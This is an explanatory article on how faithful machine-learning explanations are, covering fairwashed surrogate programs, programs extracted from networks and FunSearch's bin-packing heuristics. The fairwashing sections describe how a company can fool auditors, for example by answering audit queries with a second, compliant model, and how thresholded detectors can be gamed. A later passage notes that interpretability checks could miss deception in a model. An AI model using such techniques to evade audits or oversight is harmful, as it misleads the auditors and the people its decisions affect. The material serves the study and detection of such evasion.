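| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both relevant facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two relevant facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are very large. They appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The three explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so all of them would have passed a threshold of 97%.

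Six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that readers judge a model better when they can ask for programs that the company wouldn't have chosen to show them.

### Letting the auditor choose the sample

An auditor needs the model's answers to calculate fidelity. With those answers and each person's group, the auditor can also calculate the model's unfairness without a surrogate. LaundryML-style fairwashing is therefore mainly a danger to readers who receive only a program and a fidelity figure, and to auditors who judge the program instead of the model's decisions.

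Comparing the two sets of answers can also show that a surrogate is suspicious. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test, FRAUD-Detect, that checks whether the surrogate makes the same kinds of mistakes in both groups. Of the applicants the model refused in the lender example, the laundered list approves none of the 20 northerners but eight of the 35 southerners (23%). The honest list approves one person from each group (5% and 3%). FRAUD-Detect combines such differences into one number and flags the surrogate if the number exceeds a threshold.

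The threshold is difficult to set because surrogates that nobody has manipulated can also understate unfairness. Suppose a surrogate copies 95% of the model's approvals in both groups and approves 10% of the cases the model refused in both. By Shamsabadi and colleagues' formula, it shows 95% − 10% = 85% of the model's gap. But a lenient threshold lets a company hide more unfairness. In one COMPAS experiment, the model had a gap of 0.214. A company that knew about the test could hide the whole gap with the threshold at 0.2, and about half of it with the threshold at 0.1.

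All of this assumes the model's answers are genuine. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that runs a special interface for auditors. The auditor chooses the questions, but the company can answer them with a second, compliant model. An auditor with no other source cannot detect the switch, however many questions they ask.

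An auditor can look for manipulation by comparing the interface with what ordinary users see. In a simulation on the Adult data, the auditor used a method that guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. With 127 cross-checks in a budget of 750 queries, the auditor had a 70% chance of detecting a switch just large enough to make the company look compliant. The auditor must estimate the accuracy of the guesses independently, because a company that supplied this figure could set it low enough to pass off its manipulation as ordinary error.

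### Deploying the program itself

A lender could avoid the mismatch by using the published program to make its decisions. If it deployed the income list, the seventh applicant would get the loan. If it deployed the laundered list, the eight southerners whom the old model refused would get loans. Aïvodji and colleagues (2021) observe that fairwashing is mathematically equivalent to training a model under a fairness constraint, so the same search can produce a deceptive surrogate or a deployed program that really is fairer.

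Deploying that program doesn't show why the lender chose it, however. *X Hacking* (2024) describes searching many accurate models for one whose explanation supports a desired conclusion. Its experiments use AutoML, software that builds and compares models automatically, and SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Ordinary AutoML tools found such models on familiar datasets even with limited computing resources. A lender could search readable programs in the same way and deploy the one whose conditions look most respectable. Rejected applicants would know the true rule but not whether an equally accurate one would have approved them. Testing many candidates can also make the chosen program's accuracy look better than it is.

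The choice need not be dishonest. Ganesh and colleagues distinguish choices that developers make for a known effect from those they make by convention or arbitrarily, as with the random seed. Any of these can decide which member of a Rashomon set is used. They consider arbitrary choices most serious where people have no equivalent alternative, as in medicine or in law, where a defendant can't go to another court.

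### Checking explanations across equally good models

The income list implies that an applicant's postcode makes no difference. An auditor could test this by resubmitting the second application, with its income of 2,600 euros, under a southern postcode. The lender's model would refuse it, which would show that the list does not match the model, even if no real applicant had that combination.

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) applies this kind of check to groups of about equally good models. Metamorphic testing, a software engineering method, checks whether outputs change as expected when inputs change, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct explanation. The researchers trained 85 models to predict Californian house prices and 85 to predict wine quality. They kept the models whose error was within 15% of the best, which left 16 for house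 prices and 27 for wine quality. They explained these models with SHAP and LIME, which both score the importance of each input feature. LIME does this by fitting a simple linear model around one example.

One test changed the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs by the same amount. The highest-scoring input should have moved the prediction more, but it didn't in 6% of the house-price cases and 20% to 26% of the wine cases. Another test compared pairs of models with different top-scoring inputs. Each model should have responded more strongly to its own top input than the other model did. Where there were enough such pairs to test, 66% to 76% failed. Spieker and colleagues conclude that differences between the explanations often came from the explanation method rather than the models.

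Agreement between explanations can be just as hard to interpret. LIME gave almost all 27 wine models the same top input. That input may dominate in every model, or LIME may hide differences between them, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. The researchers used only 50 test inputs per dataset and note that the results depend on how far they changed each input. The failure rates are for importance scores and may be different for induced programs. These tests also need truthful answers to the altered inputs, so a company that controls the only interface could pass them by using a second model to answer.

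## Programs extracted from inside trained networks

An inducer given only a model's answers can't distinguish between programs that give the same answers. Researchers with access to the network can also record the numbers it computes between input and output, and build a program from those. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. The resulting programs are more likely to be faithful to the network than programs fitted to outputs alone, but so far researchers have extracted complete programs only from small networks doing simple tasks.

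### From hidden states to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduce MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. It starts from examples of a task, such as pairs of binary numbers with their sums, and trains a recurrent neural network to perform it. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps its memory in a list of numbers, the hidden state:

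```
h_i = f(h_(i-1), x_i)
y_i = g(h_i)
```

Here x_i is the i-th input, h_i is the hidden state after the network has processed it, and y_i is the output at that point. f is a smaller network that updates the hidden state, and g is another that turns the hidden state into an output.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. The permitted sizes allow about 75 million designs. MIPS tries larger and larger designs, training each from five random starting points, until one of the five trained networks gets every test example right. It then looks for a smaller design that also works.

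The weights of this network usually look random, because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, doubling every number in the hidden state makes no difference if the weights that read the hidden state are half as large. When f is linear, so that h_i = W h_(i-1) + V x_i + b, and g reads the hidden state through a matrix U, any invertible matrix A gives an equivalent network:

```
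W' = A W A⁻¹     V' = A V     b' = A b     U' = U A⁻¹
```

The new hidden state is A h, and U' multiplied by A h still equals U h. MIPS chooses A so that many weights become 0 or 1, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

Without this simplification, an extracted program can be too obscure to understand. For a network that adds the last five numbers it has read, the unsimplified program contains lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480` and returns `-d+483`. The simplified program stores the last five numbers in five variables and returns `a+b+c+d+e`. Both programs are correct and readable line by line, but few people would recognise that the first computes a sum.

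MIPS next replaces the hidden states with bits or whole numbers. When the inputs are also bits or whole numbers, the hidden states often form tight clusters or a regular grid. Suppose the hidden state is a single number with recorded values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. All the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values equal 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, and MIPS can store them as 1, 2, 4 and 5. The network is now a finite-state machine, which has a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each input.

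In the last step, MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce the table. It uses logical formulas for bits and linear regression for linear functions of whole numbers. For anything else, it tries every expression of up to six symbols. It then puts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop to complete the program.

### Adding two binary numbers

For binary addition, the network receives two numbers one pair of digits at a time, starting with the lowest digits. The smallest successful network had a two-dimensional hidden state. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states and found four tight clusters, which is enough to represent two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways to assign the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program.

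Under that labelling, one bit is the digit that the network outputs and the other is the carry. With four states and four possible pairs of digits, the full table has 16 rows. The previous output digit never affects the next state, however, and only the number of ones among the carry and the two new digits matters, so four rows are enough:

| Ones among carry and digits | Output digit | New carry |
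|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS expresses this table in two lines, where a is the output digit, b is the carry, and c and d are the new digits:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The symbol `^` means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 (0011) and 6 (0110), the program goes through these steps:

| Digits of 3 and 6 | Carry in | Output digit | Carry out |
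|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The outputs, written with the lowest digit last, are 1001, which is 9. Engineers call this method a ripple-carry adder, the binary version of the column addition that children learn. Nobody programmed the network to use a carry. Readers still have to work out that b is the carry, because the variable names are arbitrary.

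Michaud and colleagues also translated the program by hand into Dafny, a language with tools for proving that code meets a specification. They proved that the program correctly adds every pair of ten-digit binary numbers. The proof covers only the program, so the evidence that the network adds correctly is still its performance on test examples.

### Thirty-two tasks out of 62

MIPS produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, solved 30 of the 62 from examples, with three attempts at each. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

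The researchers had dropped any task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures are failures of extraction. In the journal version of the paper, Michaud and colleagues list which kind of formula each task calls for:

| Kind of formula | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 18 | 17 |
| Logical formula | 15 | 10 |
| Search through short expressions | 27 | 5 |
| None expected to work | 2 | 0 |

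MIPS was reliable on linear tasks but mostly failed when it had to search for a less regular formula. Eleven of its 32 successes were on closely related tasks. Six of these involve summing the last few numbers, and five involve returning a number from a few steps earlier.

Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for the failures. In some networks, noise put a few wrong numbers in the table, so no short formula fitted it exactly, although a person could have guessed the rule from it. Other networks stored information as continuous quantities, which MIPS can't convert into a limited number of states. This happened when the task was to find the most frequent number so far.

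Even a successful extraction can be hard to interpret. The expression `c and d` is enough to compute "and" for two bits, but the program that MIPS extracted keeps two variables, one with a six-part formula, and stores information about earlier bits that never affects the output. The network may contain this extra computation, or it may result from how MIPS labelled the clusters. Comparing the network's answers with the program's can't show which explanation is right, because both solve the task perfectly. Michaud and colleagues didn't test their programs by putting them back into the networks.

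### A transformer built for extraction

Today's language models are transformers, which process a whole sequence using two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, and small networks called MLPs transform the information at each position. A transformer typically overlaps many features in the same list of numbers, so researchers can't simply treat each number as a variable in a program.

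Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this problem by changing the transformer. Their Discrete Transformer keeps every intermediate result as a separate number. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each MLP usually reads two numbers and returns one. At the start of training, a component reads a weighted mixture of the available numbers. Lowering a temperature setting from 10 to 0.1 during training gradually turns the mixture into a choice of one number.

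The heads and the MLPs need different extraction methods. For each head, the researchers test whether its recorded behaviour fits copying from a fixed distance back, such as the previous position, or copying the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. For each MLP, they record inputs and outputs and run PySR, a tool that evolves formulas to fit data. This is ordinary program induction applied to a component with only two inputs. They then work backwards from the output, replacing each variable with its formula and dropping variables that contribute almost nothing.

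One task is to return 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Let x be the current bit and p the previous one. The network had two heads that both copied p, and after combining them the extracted program is:

```
m = 3.57 * (p - 0.41) * (x - 0.41) - 0.61
output = -0.56*m + 0.17*x + 0.17*p
```

When multiplied out, this expression is very close to x + p − 2xp, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. The researchers used algebra software for this step, and most readers would struggle to see what the program does without it.

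The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. The other four had the following scores:

| Task | Program's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Binary addition | 0.99 |
| Checking for balanced parentheses | 0.98 |
| Dividing a binary number by three | 0.67 |
| Simulating motion in a magnetic field | 0.02 |

In all four cases, the program's error was about as large as the network's training error, so the restricted networks had probably failed to learn the tasks. One of these tasks was binary addition, which MIPS had solved. MIPS can't handle continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, but this method worked on five tasks that involve them. The score of 20 out of 24 isn't comparable with MIPS's 32 out of 62, because Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula language couldn't express.

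The restrictions also affect what a single component can compute. One test network couldn't compute the parity of three bits, which depends on all three at once, when each MLP was limited to two inputs, but it could with three. Larger limits made some other formulas harder to find, though.

The programs also depend on the layout of the data. For running totals, each sequence contains ten inputs followed by the totals, so the next number to add is always nine positions back. The extracted program relies on this fixed distance to find the number it adds to the latest total, so it would pick the wrong number in sequences of another length.

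### Two designs for the same task

Zhang and colleagues found that they could steer the network towards different but equivalent programs. When the task was to return the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally learned this formula:

```
max(x, p) = p + ReLU(x - p)
```

ReLU returns positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for all others. When the researchers removed all the MLPs, the network could no longer do this arithmetic. Instead, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number and copy it.

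They also trained networks to simulate a mass on a spring, where x_t is the outside force at time t and y_t is the position. The usual extracted program was:

```
y_t = y_(t-1) - y_(t-2) + x_t
```

When they prevented the network from using the two previous positions, it learned another rule:

```
y_t = -y_(t-3) + x_t + x_(t-1)
```

The rules are equivalent. Under the usual rule, y_(t-1) equals y_(t-2) − y_(t-3) + x_(t-1), and substituting this into the usual rule gives the other rule.

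The income and postcode lists for the second imaginary lender gave conflicting descriptions of one model, and neither was faithful to it. The two spring programs could both be faithful, each to its own network. The networks' outputs would not reveal which one used which rule, so an observer would have to look inside them. Even then, the programs wouldn't explain why the rules differ. Someone who received only the three-step rule might look for a physical reason for the delay, when the delay exists because the researchers hid the two most recent positions.

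### Ordinary transformers and three-line programs

Networks designed for extraction tell us little about other networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small transformers of a standard design and translated their weights into a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. The translation preserves the network's behaviour if one type of layer behaves approximately linearly, but the resulting program can be enormous. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most common character in a string was 16,201,616 lines long.

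The researchers then removed parts of the program and checked whether it still gave the same answers as the network. For the task of finding the most common character, this left three lines, which count how often each character appears and output the one with the highest count. They also reduced the 56-line translation of a one-layer network trained on the same task to an equivalent three-line program.

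They counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended on whether the network could also handle longer inputs than it had seen in training:

| Type of task | Network handles longer inputs | Tasks | Programs extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic tasks | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | yes | 14 | 9 |
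| Formal languages | no | 3 | 0 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the networks that failed on longer inputs relied on tangled shortcuts for which no short program exists. The random seed, the architecture and when training stopped all affected whether a network handled longer inputs, and so whether extraction worked. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task, might therefore differ in whether they have a short program to extract.

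### Python for attention heads

A language model trained on general text does too many things for one short program to describe. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) instead looked for a program for each attention head. They studied 1,664 heads in BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to the tokens it takes information from, and these weights add up to one. The weights for all the tokens form a table called the attention matrix. Hayes and colleagues wanted Python functions that could predict this matrix from the text alone.

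The researchers recorded each head's attention on sentences from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and selected the strongest 2.5% of the weights. They gave examples to another language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to write a function that reproduced the pattern. They scored the function, showed Claude the sentences on which the function had done best and worst, and asked for one revision. Producing the whole library cost about $150.

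The score is intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between the real matrix A and the predicted matrix Â:

```
IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(A_ij, Â_ij) / Σ max(A_ij, Â_ij)
```

Suppose a head processes the three words "The cat slept", and a very simple program puts all its weight on the first word:

| Word being processed | Head's weights on "The", "cat", "slept" | Program's weights |
|---|---|---|
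| The | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cat | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| slept | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1, 0, 0 |

The smaller weights in each pair add up to 1 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.3, and the larger weights add up to 1 + 1.3 + 1.4 = 3.7. IoU is a fairly strict measure, since the program scores 2.3 / 3.7, or 62%, even though it puts 77% of its weight in the right places. But the example shows that a program can score well without encoding anything about grammar or meaning.

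When Hayes and colleagues chose the best program in the library for each head, the mean IoU was 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix to their paper gives lower means of 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference. Programs fitted BERT less well. Its tokens can draw on later words as well as earlier ones, which allows more complicated patterns.

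### Programs written for other heads

Claude wrote a program for each head, but a program written for a different head scored higher for 95.8% of GPT-2's heads and 99.9% of TinyLlama's. Hayes and colleagues didn't make this comparison for Llama-3B.

| Model | Mean IoU of the head's own program | Mean IoU of the best program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 61% |
| TinyLlama | 28% | 67% |

Part of the reason is the number of competing programs. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so a head's own program had to beat 143 others, and in TinyLlama it had to beat 703. The percentages imply that a head's own program came first for about six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama. If every program in a model's library were equally likely to win, the expected number would be one in each model. By this measure, writing a program specifically for a TinyLlama head gave no advantage.

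Hayes and colleagues also note that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. A large share of GPT-2's heads put most of their weight on the first token, so one good program for this pattern can score higher than many programs written for individual heads. Those programs may also have copied accidental details from the few sentences in the prompt, which would lower their scores on new sentences.

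The scores therefore reflect a search through a library more than Claude's ability to explain a particular head. More often than not, Claude wrote the program shown beside a head after seeing a different head's behaviour, and the program was selected because it had the highest score, so a reader might mistake it for an analysis of the head it appears beside.

### Putting the programs into the model

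Hayes and colleagues then tested whether the language models still worked when programs replaced their attention patterns. As a model processed text, they replaced a head's attention matrix with the one its best program predicted. They started with the heads that had the highest IoU and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next token.

In the best case, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by 16% on average. Perplexity rose less when the replaced heads had higher overlap (IoU). But a small increase could also mean that the heads hardly mattered, so the researchers deleted the same heads by setting their contribution to zero. They also tried inserting programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical pattern in place of a first-token pattern.

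Wrong programs raised perplexity by more than 1,000% once they had replaced between 5% and 10% of heads. Deleting heads did much less damage, presumably because a deleted head sends the rest of the model no information rather than misplaced information, so deletion is the harder baseline to beat. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the chosen programs did better than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the first heads they replaced in that model contributed almost nothing.

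The same problem affects their results on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Programs could replace 30% to 40% of heads without a significant loss of accuracy, and the researchers conclude that their method almost completely captures what those heads do. But deleting heads preserved accuracy about as well as replacing them with programs, until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's had been deleted or replaced. For these two models, the benchmark results mostly show that many heads are dispensable. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3B are better evidence that the programs capture something the models use.

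The programs also replace only part of each head. They predict which tokens the head takes information from, but the head's remaining weights still determine what information it takes and how it passes that information on.

### Substitution and agreement

The first imaginary lender illustrates the difference between substitution and agreement. Suppose one component of its model deducts 600 euros from income for each missed payment, and the rest checks whether at least 1,800 euros remain. A proposed program for the component deducts 600 euros if any payments were missed, however many.

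| Income | Missed payments | Original model | With the program | With the component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 2,300 | 1 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| 2,900 | 1 | approve | approve | approve |
| 3,400 | 3 | refuse | approve | approve |
| 5,000 | 0 | approve | approve | approve |

The program preserves four of the five decisions, but deleting the component already preserves three. The component affects only two of these decisions, and the program gets one of them right. If nobody in the sample had missed a payment, the program and deletion would both have scored 100%, much as they were indistinguishable for TinyLlama's first heads.

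Agreement would compare the program's deductions with the component's, while substitution tests whether the differences change the model's decisions. A program that deducted 650 euros per missed payment would give the wrong deduction for all three applicants with missed payments, but it would preserve all five decisions. Passing the substitution test shows that a program preserves the model's decisions on the tested inputs, but not that it calculates the deduction the way the component does, since a lookup table would also pass. When the program replaces the entire model, no other part is left to test, so substitution gives the same information as fidelity.

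Causal tests of this kind rule out many bad explanations, but more than one explanation can still pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and that several algorithms could match its internal states in causal tests.

Whether a simplified model matches the original also depends on the inputs. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes experiments on trained models with simplified internal representations. The simplified versions behaved like the originals on familiar data but differed on unfamiliar data, where they often performed worse. People who studied only the simplified versions would have underestimated what the originals could do.

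This could be dangerous if the program were part of a safety check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, asks whether a model is safe if researchers find no mechanism for deception in a readable stand-in for it. The model might not be safe, because a program could pass Huang and colleagues' 90% threshold even if it left out misbehaviour that occurs on one input in a thousand.

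### How the mechanism and the code came about

All of these programs describe a network after training. The two-line program for adding binary numbers shows what the carry does, but not how the network came to use one or how many of the five training attempts failed. Other researchers could repeat the training and study it because Michaud and colleagues published their data and code, but they couldn't reconstruct the training process from the program.

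The attention programs have a further hidden stage, because a language model wrote them. The prompt, which Hayes and colleagues describe, gave Claude strong hints to look for positional patterns, such as attention to the previous or first token, for grammatical patterns, and for mixtures of the two. It is therefore unsurprising that the library contains many such programs. Claude may also have recognised these patterns from published research on attention heads instead of working them out from the examples, and the finished code would look the same either way.

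The programs could also use spaCy, a software library for analysing language, whose grammatical parser is itself a trained model. A line of code that looks up the subject of a verb is easy to read, but the calculation behind it is another black box. Researchers can measure how well such a program works without knowing how Claude wrote it or how the parser found the subject. But the scores compare only the programs Claude wrote, so researchers can't tell from them whether Claude missed a better explanation.

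## Bin-packing programs evolved by a language model

Claude's attention programs describe parts of other models. Language models can also write programs that are deployed to make decisions directly. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether people can understand one group of these programs, written to pack items into bins, by reading them.

### Packing items as they arrive

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few equal-capacity bins as possible. It comes up in cutting materials and scheduling jobs on computer clusters. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next one appears.

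A common approach uses a priority function to score every bin that has room, based on the bin's free space and the item's size. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. "Best fit" gives the highest score to the bin with the least free space, and "worst fit" gives it to the part-filled bin with the most. "First fit" uses the first bin in the list that has room.

### How FunSearch works

In December 2023, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced a search method called FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Its language model was Codey, a Google model trained on code. Codey was frozen, meaning that its weights stayed the same throughout. For bin packing, the researchers wrote most of the program by hand and let FunSearch rewrite only the priority function, starting from best fit. Each round has four steps:

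1. FunSearch picks two functions from a database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and adds the opening line of a third function.
3. Codey writes the rest of the third function.
4. An evaluator runs the new function on practice problems and counts the bins it uses. It discards functions that crash or run too long and stores the others with their scores.

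FunSearch receives only the total number of bins each function used, not the correct bin for each item. An inducer that imitates a model, by contrast, has the model's outputs to reproduce.

The database groups functions that have identical scores on every practice problem. FunSearch chooses group i with this probability:

```
p_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)
```

Here s_i is the group's score and T is a temperature that falls from 0.1 towards zero and then resets. At a temperature of 0.1, a group that scores 0.1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked, and at 0.05 it is 7.4 times as likely. Within a group, FunSearch is more likely to pick shorter functions. It also runs ten separate populations, and every four hours it replaces the five weakest with copies of good functions from the others. The results in the paper took about a million samples from Codey.

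The researchers used two kinds of packing problem. In the "uniform" problem, bins have a capacity of 150 and every item size from 20 to 100 is equally likely. In the "Weibull" problem, bins have a capacity of 100 and item sizes follow a Weibull probability distribution, with sizes near 40 the most common. The table shows how many bins each method used above a lower bound on the number needed.

| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch's program |
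|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Uniform, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the researchers repeated the Weibull search ten times, and it beat both standard methods every time.

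Romera-Paredes and colleagues also write that FunSearch's programs "tend to be interpretable". They mean that the programs are clearly easier to read and understand than the lists of numbers that many other search methods produce.

### Working through c12

The best program for the uniform problem is known as c12, after its figure number in the supplement. It scores each bin by the gap that would remain after adding the item:

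```
gap = free_space - item
if gap <= 2:       score = 4
else if gap <= 3:  score = 3
else if gap <= 5:  score = 2
else if gap <= 7:  score = 1
else if gap <= 9:  score = 0.9
else if gap <= 12: score = 0.95
else if gap <= 15: score = 0.97
else if gap <= 18: score = 0.98
else if gap <= 20: score = 0.98
else if gap <= 21: score = 0.98
else:              score = 0.99
```

Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and there are three bins to choose from.

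| Free space | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 2 |
| 75 | 15 | 0.97 |
| 150 (empty) | 90 | 0.99 |

The item goes into the first bin, where it fits tightly. Without that bin, c12 would open the empty bin, because 0.99 is higher than 0.97. Best fit would instead use the bin with 75 free and leave a gap of 15, which no later item could fill because the smallest item has size 20. c12 leaves that bin available for an item of 68 to 75, which would fit tightly, or one of 53 or less, which would leave usable space.

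Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, a study they revised in 2026, simplify c12 by reasoning about the code. There is always an empty bin, and even the largest item leaves a gap of 50 in it, so some bin always scores 0.99. A bin with a gap between 8 and 21 scores less than that and can never win. Five of the eleven branches are therefore unnecessary, and c12 comes down to two instructions:

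- If an item would leave a gap of 7 or less somewhere, put it in one of the tightest such bins.
- Otherwise, put it in the first bin where it would leave a gap of more than 21.

Herrmann and Pallez tested a version that always takes the tightest of the small gaps. It used as many bins as c12 on 68.8% of 1,000 problems and never differed by more than one bin.

They suggest two reasons why c12 beats best fit. Since no item is smaller than 20, a gap smaller than 20 can never be filled. And when many items are still to come, a bin that c12 leaves alone will probably get a better match later. The second reason implies that c12 should do badly when there are few items, so someone who understands c12 can tell not to use it then. On problems with fewer than 90 items, it did use more bins than best fit on average.

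FunSearch's preference for short functions did not remove the five useless branches because it affected only which functions went into prompts. The researchers chose the final program by its score on a separate set of problems. They also deleted unused lines and renamed variables in the published functions, but c12's extra branches do run, so they are not unused in the ordinary sense.

### Why c14 is harder to understand

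The best program for the Weibull problem, c14, is much shorter. In plainer notation, its three lines are:

```
every bin:             score = (free - most_free)² / item + free² / item² + free² / item³
if free > item:        change the sign of the score
all bins but the first: subtract the previous bin's score from the second line
```

`free` is the free space in a bin, and `most_free` is the largest free space in any bin. The program scores only bins with room for the item. The first line calculates a score for each bin. The second makes the score negative unless the item would fill the bin exactly. The third subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score.

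Each operation is easy to state, but the last one has odd consequences. Suppose an item of size 50 arrives and three bins have 60, 75 and 100 units free. The bin with 100 units free is empty.

| Free space, in list order | Scores after the second line | Scores after the third line | Chosen bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 75, 100 | −33.5, −14.8, −4.1 | −33.5, 18.7, 10.7 | 75 |
| 75, 60, 100 | −14.8, −33.5, −4.1 | −14.8, −18.7, 29.4 | 100 |

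The item and the free spaces are the same in both rows, but c14 makes a different choice because the first two bins have swapped places. Without the third line, it would open the empty bin both times. Herrmann and Pallez found that the first two lines alone select an exact fit if there is one and otherwise almost always open a new bin. The third line, whose purpose is the least obvious, therefore lets c14 make ordinary use of part-filled bins.

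At this point Herrmann and Pallez stopped relying on the code and ran experiments. They packed 50,000 items and compared each of c14's choices with the choice worst fit would have made. When neither opened a new bin, they usually picked the same one. But c14 often opened a new bin when worst fit would have used an old one, mostly in cases where worst fit would have left a gap of less than about 20. This gave them an approximate description of c14:

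- Use an exact fit if there is one.
- Otherwise, apply worst fit to the bins where the gap would be more than about 20.
- If there are none, open a new bin.

Elsewhere Herrmann and Pallez give the threshold as 21, and neither number appears in the code. As with c12, the threshold makes sense because fewer than one item in ten has a size of 20 or less under this Weibull distribution, so a gap smaller than the threshold will rarely be filled. They acknowledge that c14 often departs from their description. One reason, as the swapped bins show, is that no rule that ignores the order of the bins could match c14 exactly.

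The analysis took scheduling expertise and several failed attempts. Herrmann and Pallez conclude that they had to study c14 as they would have studied a complete black box. They define interpretability more strictly than Romera-Paredes and colleagues do, requiring that a user be able to predict a method's results correctly and efficiently. This definition is close to comprehensibility, and by that standard c14 is readable but not comprehensible. Their evidence is their own experience, and they did not test other readers.

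Comments in the code may not help either. Herrmann and Pallez also examined a program from a later system, Evolution of Heuristics, in which a language model writes a description of its idea along with the code. One comment in the program describes a term as penalising large bins. But the term adds 0.8 to the score of bins with far more space than the item needs and only 0.3 to the score of the others, so it favours large bins.

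### A rule with two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez turned what they had learned into a simpler rule with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

- If the item would leave a gap of at most a somewhere, use the tightest such bin.
- Otherwise, choose among the bins where the gap would be larger than about b, using a standard method such as first fit or worst fit.
- If there are none, open a new bin.

They tried many values of a and b and compared the best combination with the evolved programs on 1,000 problems of each kind.

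| Problem | Second step | a | b | Improvement on evolved program | Improvement on best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | first fit | 5 | 24 | 0.71% (c12) | 2.71% |
| Weibull | worst fit | 1 | 21 | 0.12% (c14) | 3.39% |

The new rule improves on c14 by only about one bin in 800. This is stronger evidence that c14's complexity is unnecessary than that the new rule works better in practice.

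Finding good values for a and b took a few minutes on a laptop, while the FunSearch supplement estimates that a search with two million samples, on a different problem, would cost $800 to $1,400. But Herrmann and Pallez already knew from FunSearch that best fit could be beaten on these problems, and they concede that this may have helped them find a better rule.

### Performance on other problems

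Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested five evolved programs and five standard methods on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit did best overall, using 5.85% more bins than the lower bound on average. The worst method on every dataset was c14, which used 113% more bins than the lower bound.

The exception among the evolved programs was c12, which came second overall. This may be because the thresholds in its simplified version are fixed sizes, 7 and 21, while bins in nine of the datasets hold at least 1,000. Most gaps there would be larger than 21, so c12 would usually put the item in the first bin with room, much as first fit does. A reader could work this out from the code before running any tests, but probably could not have predicted c14's failure from its three lines.

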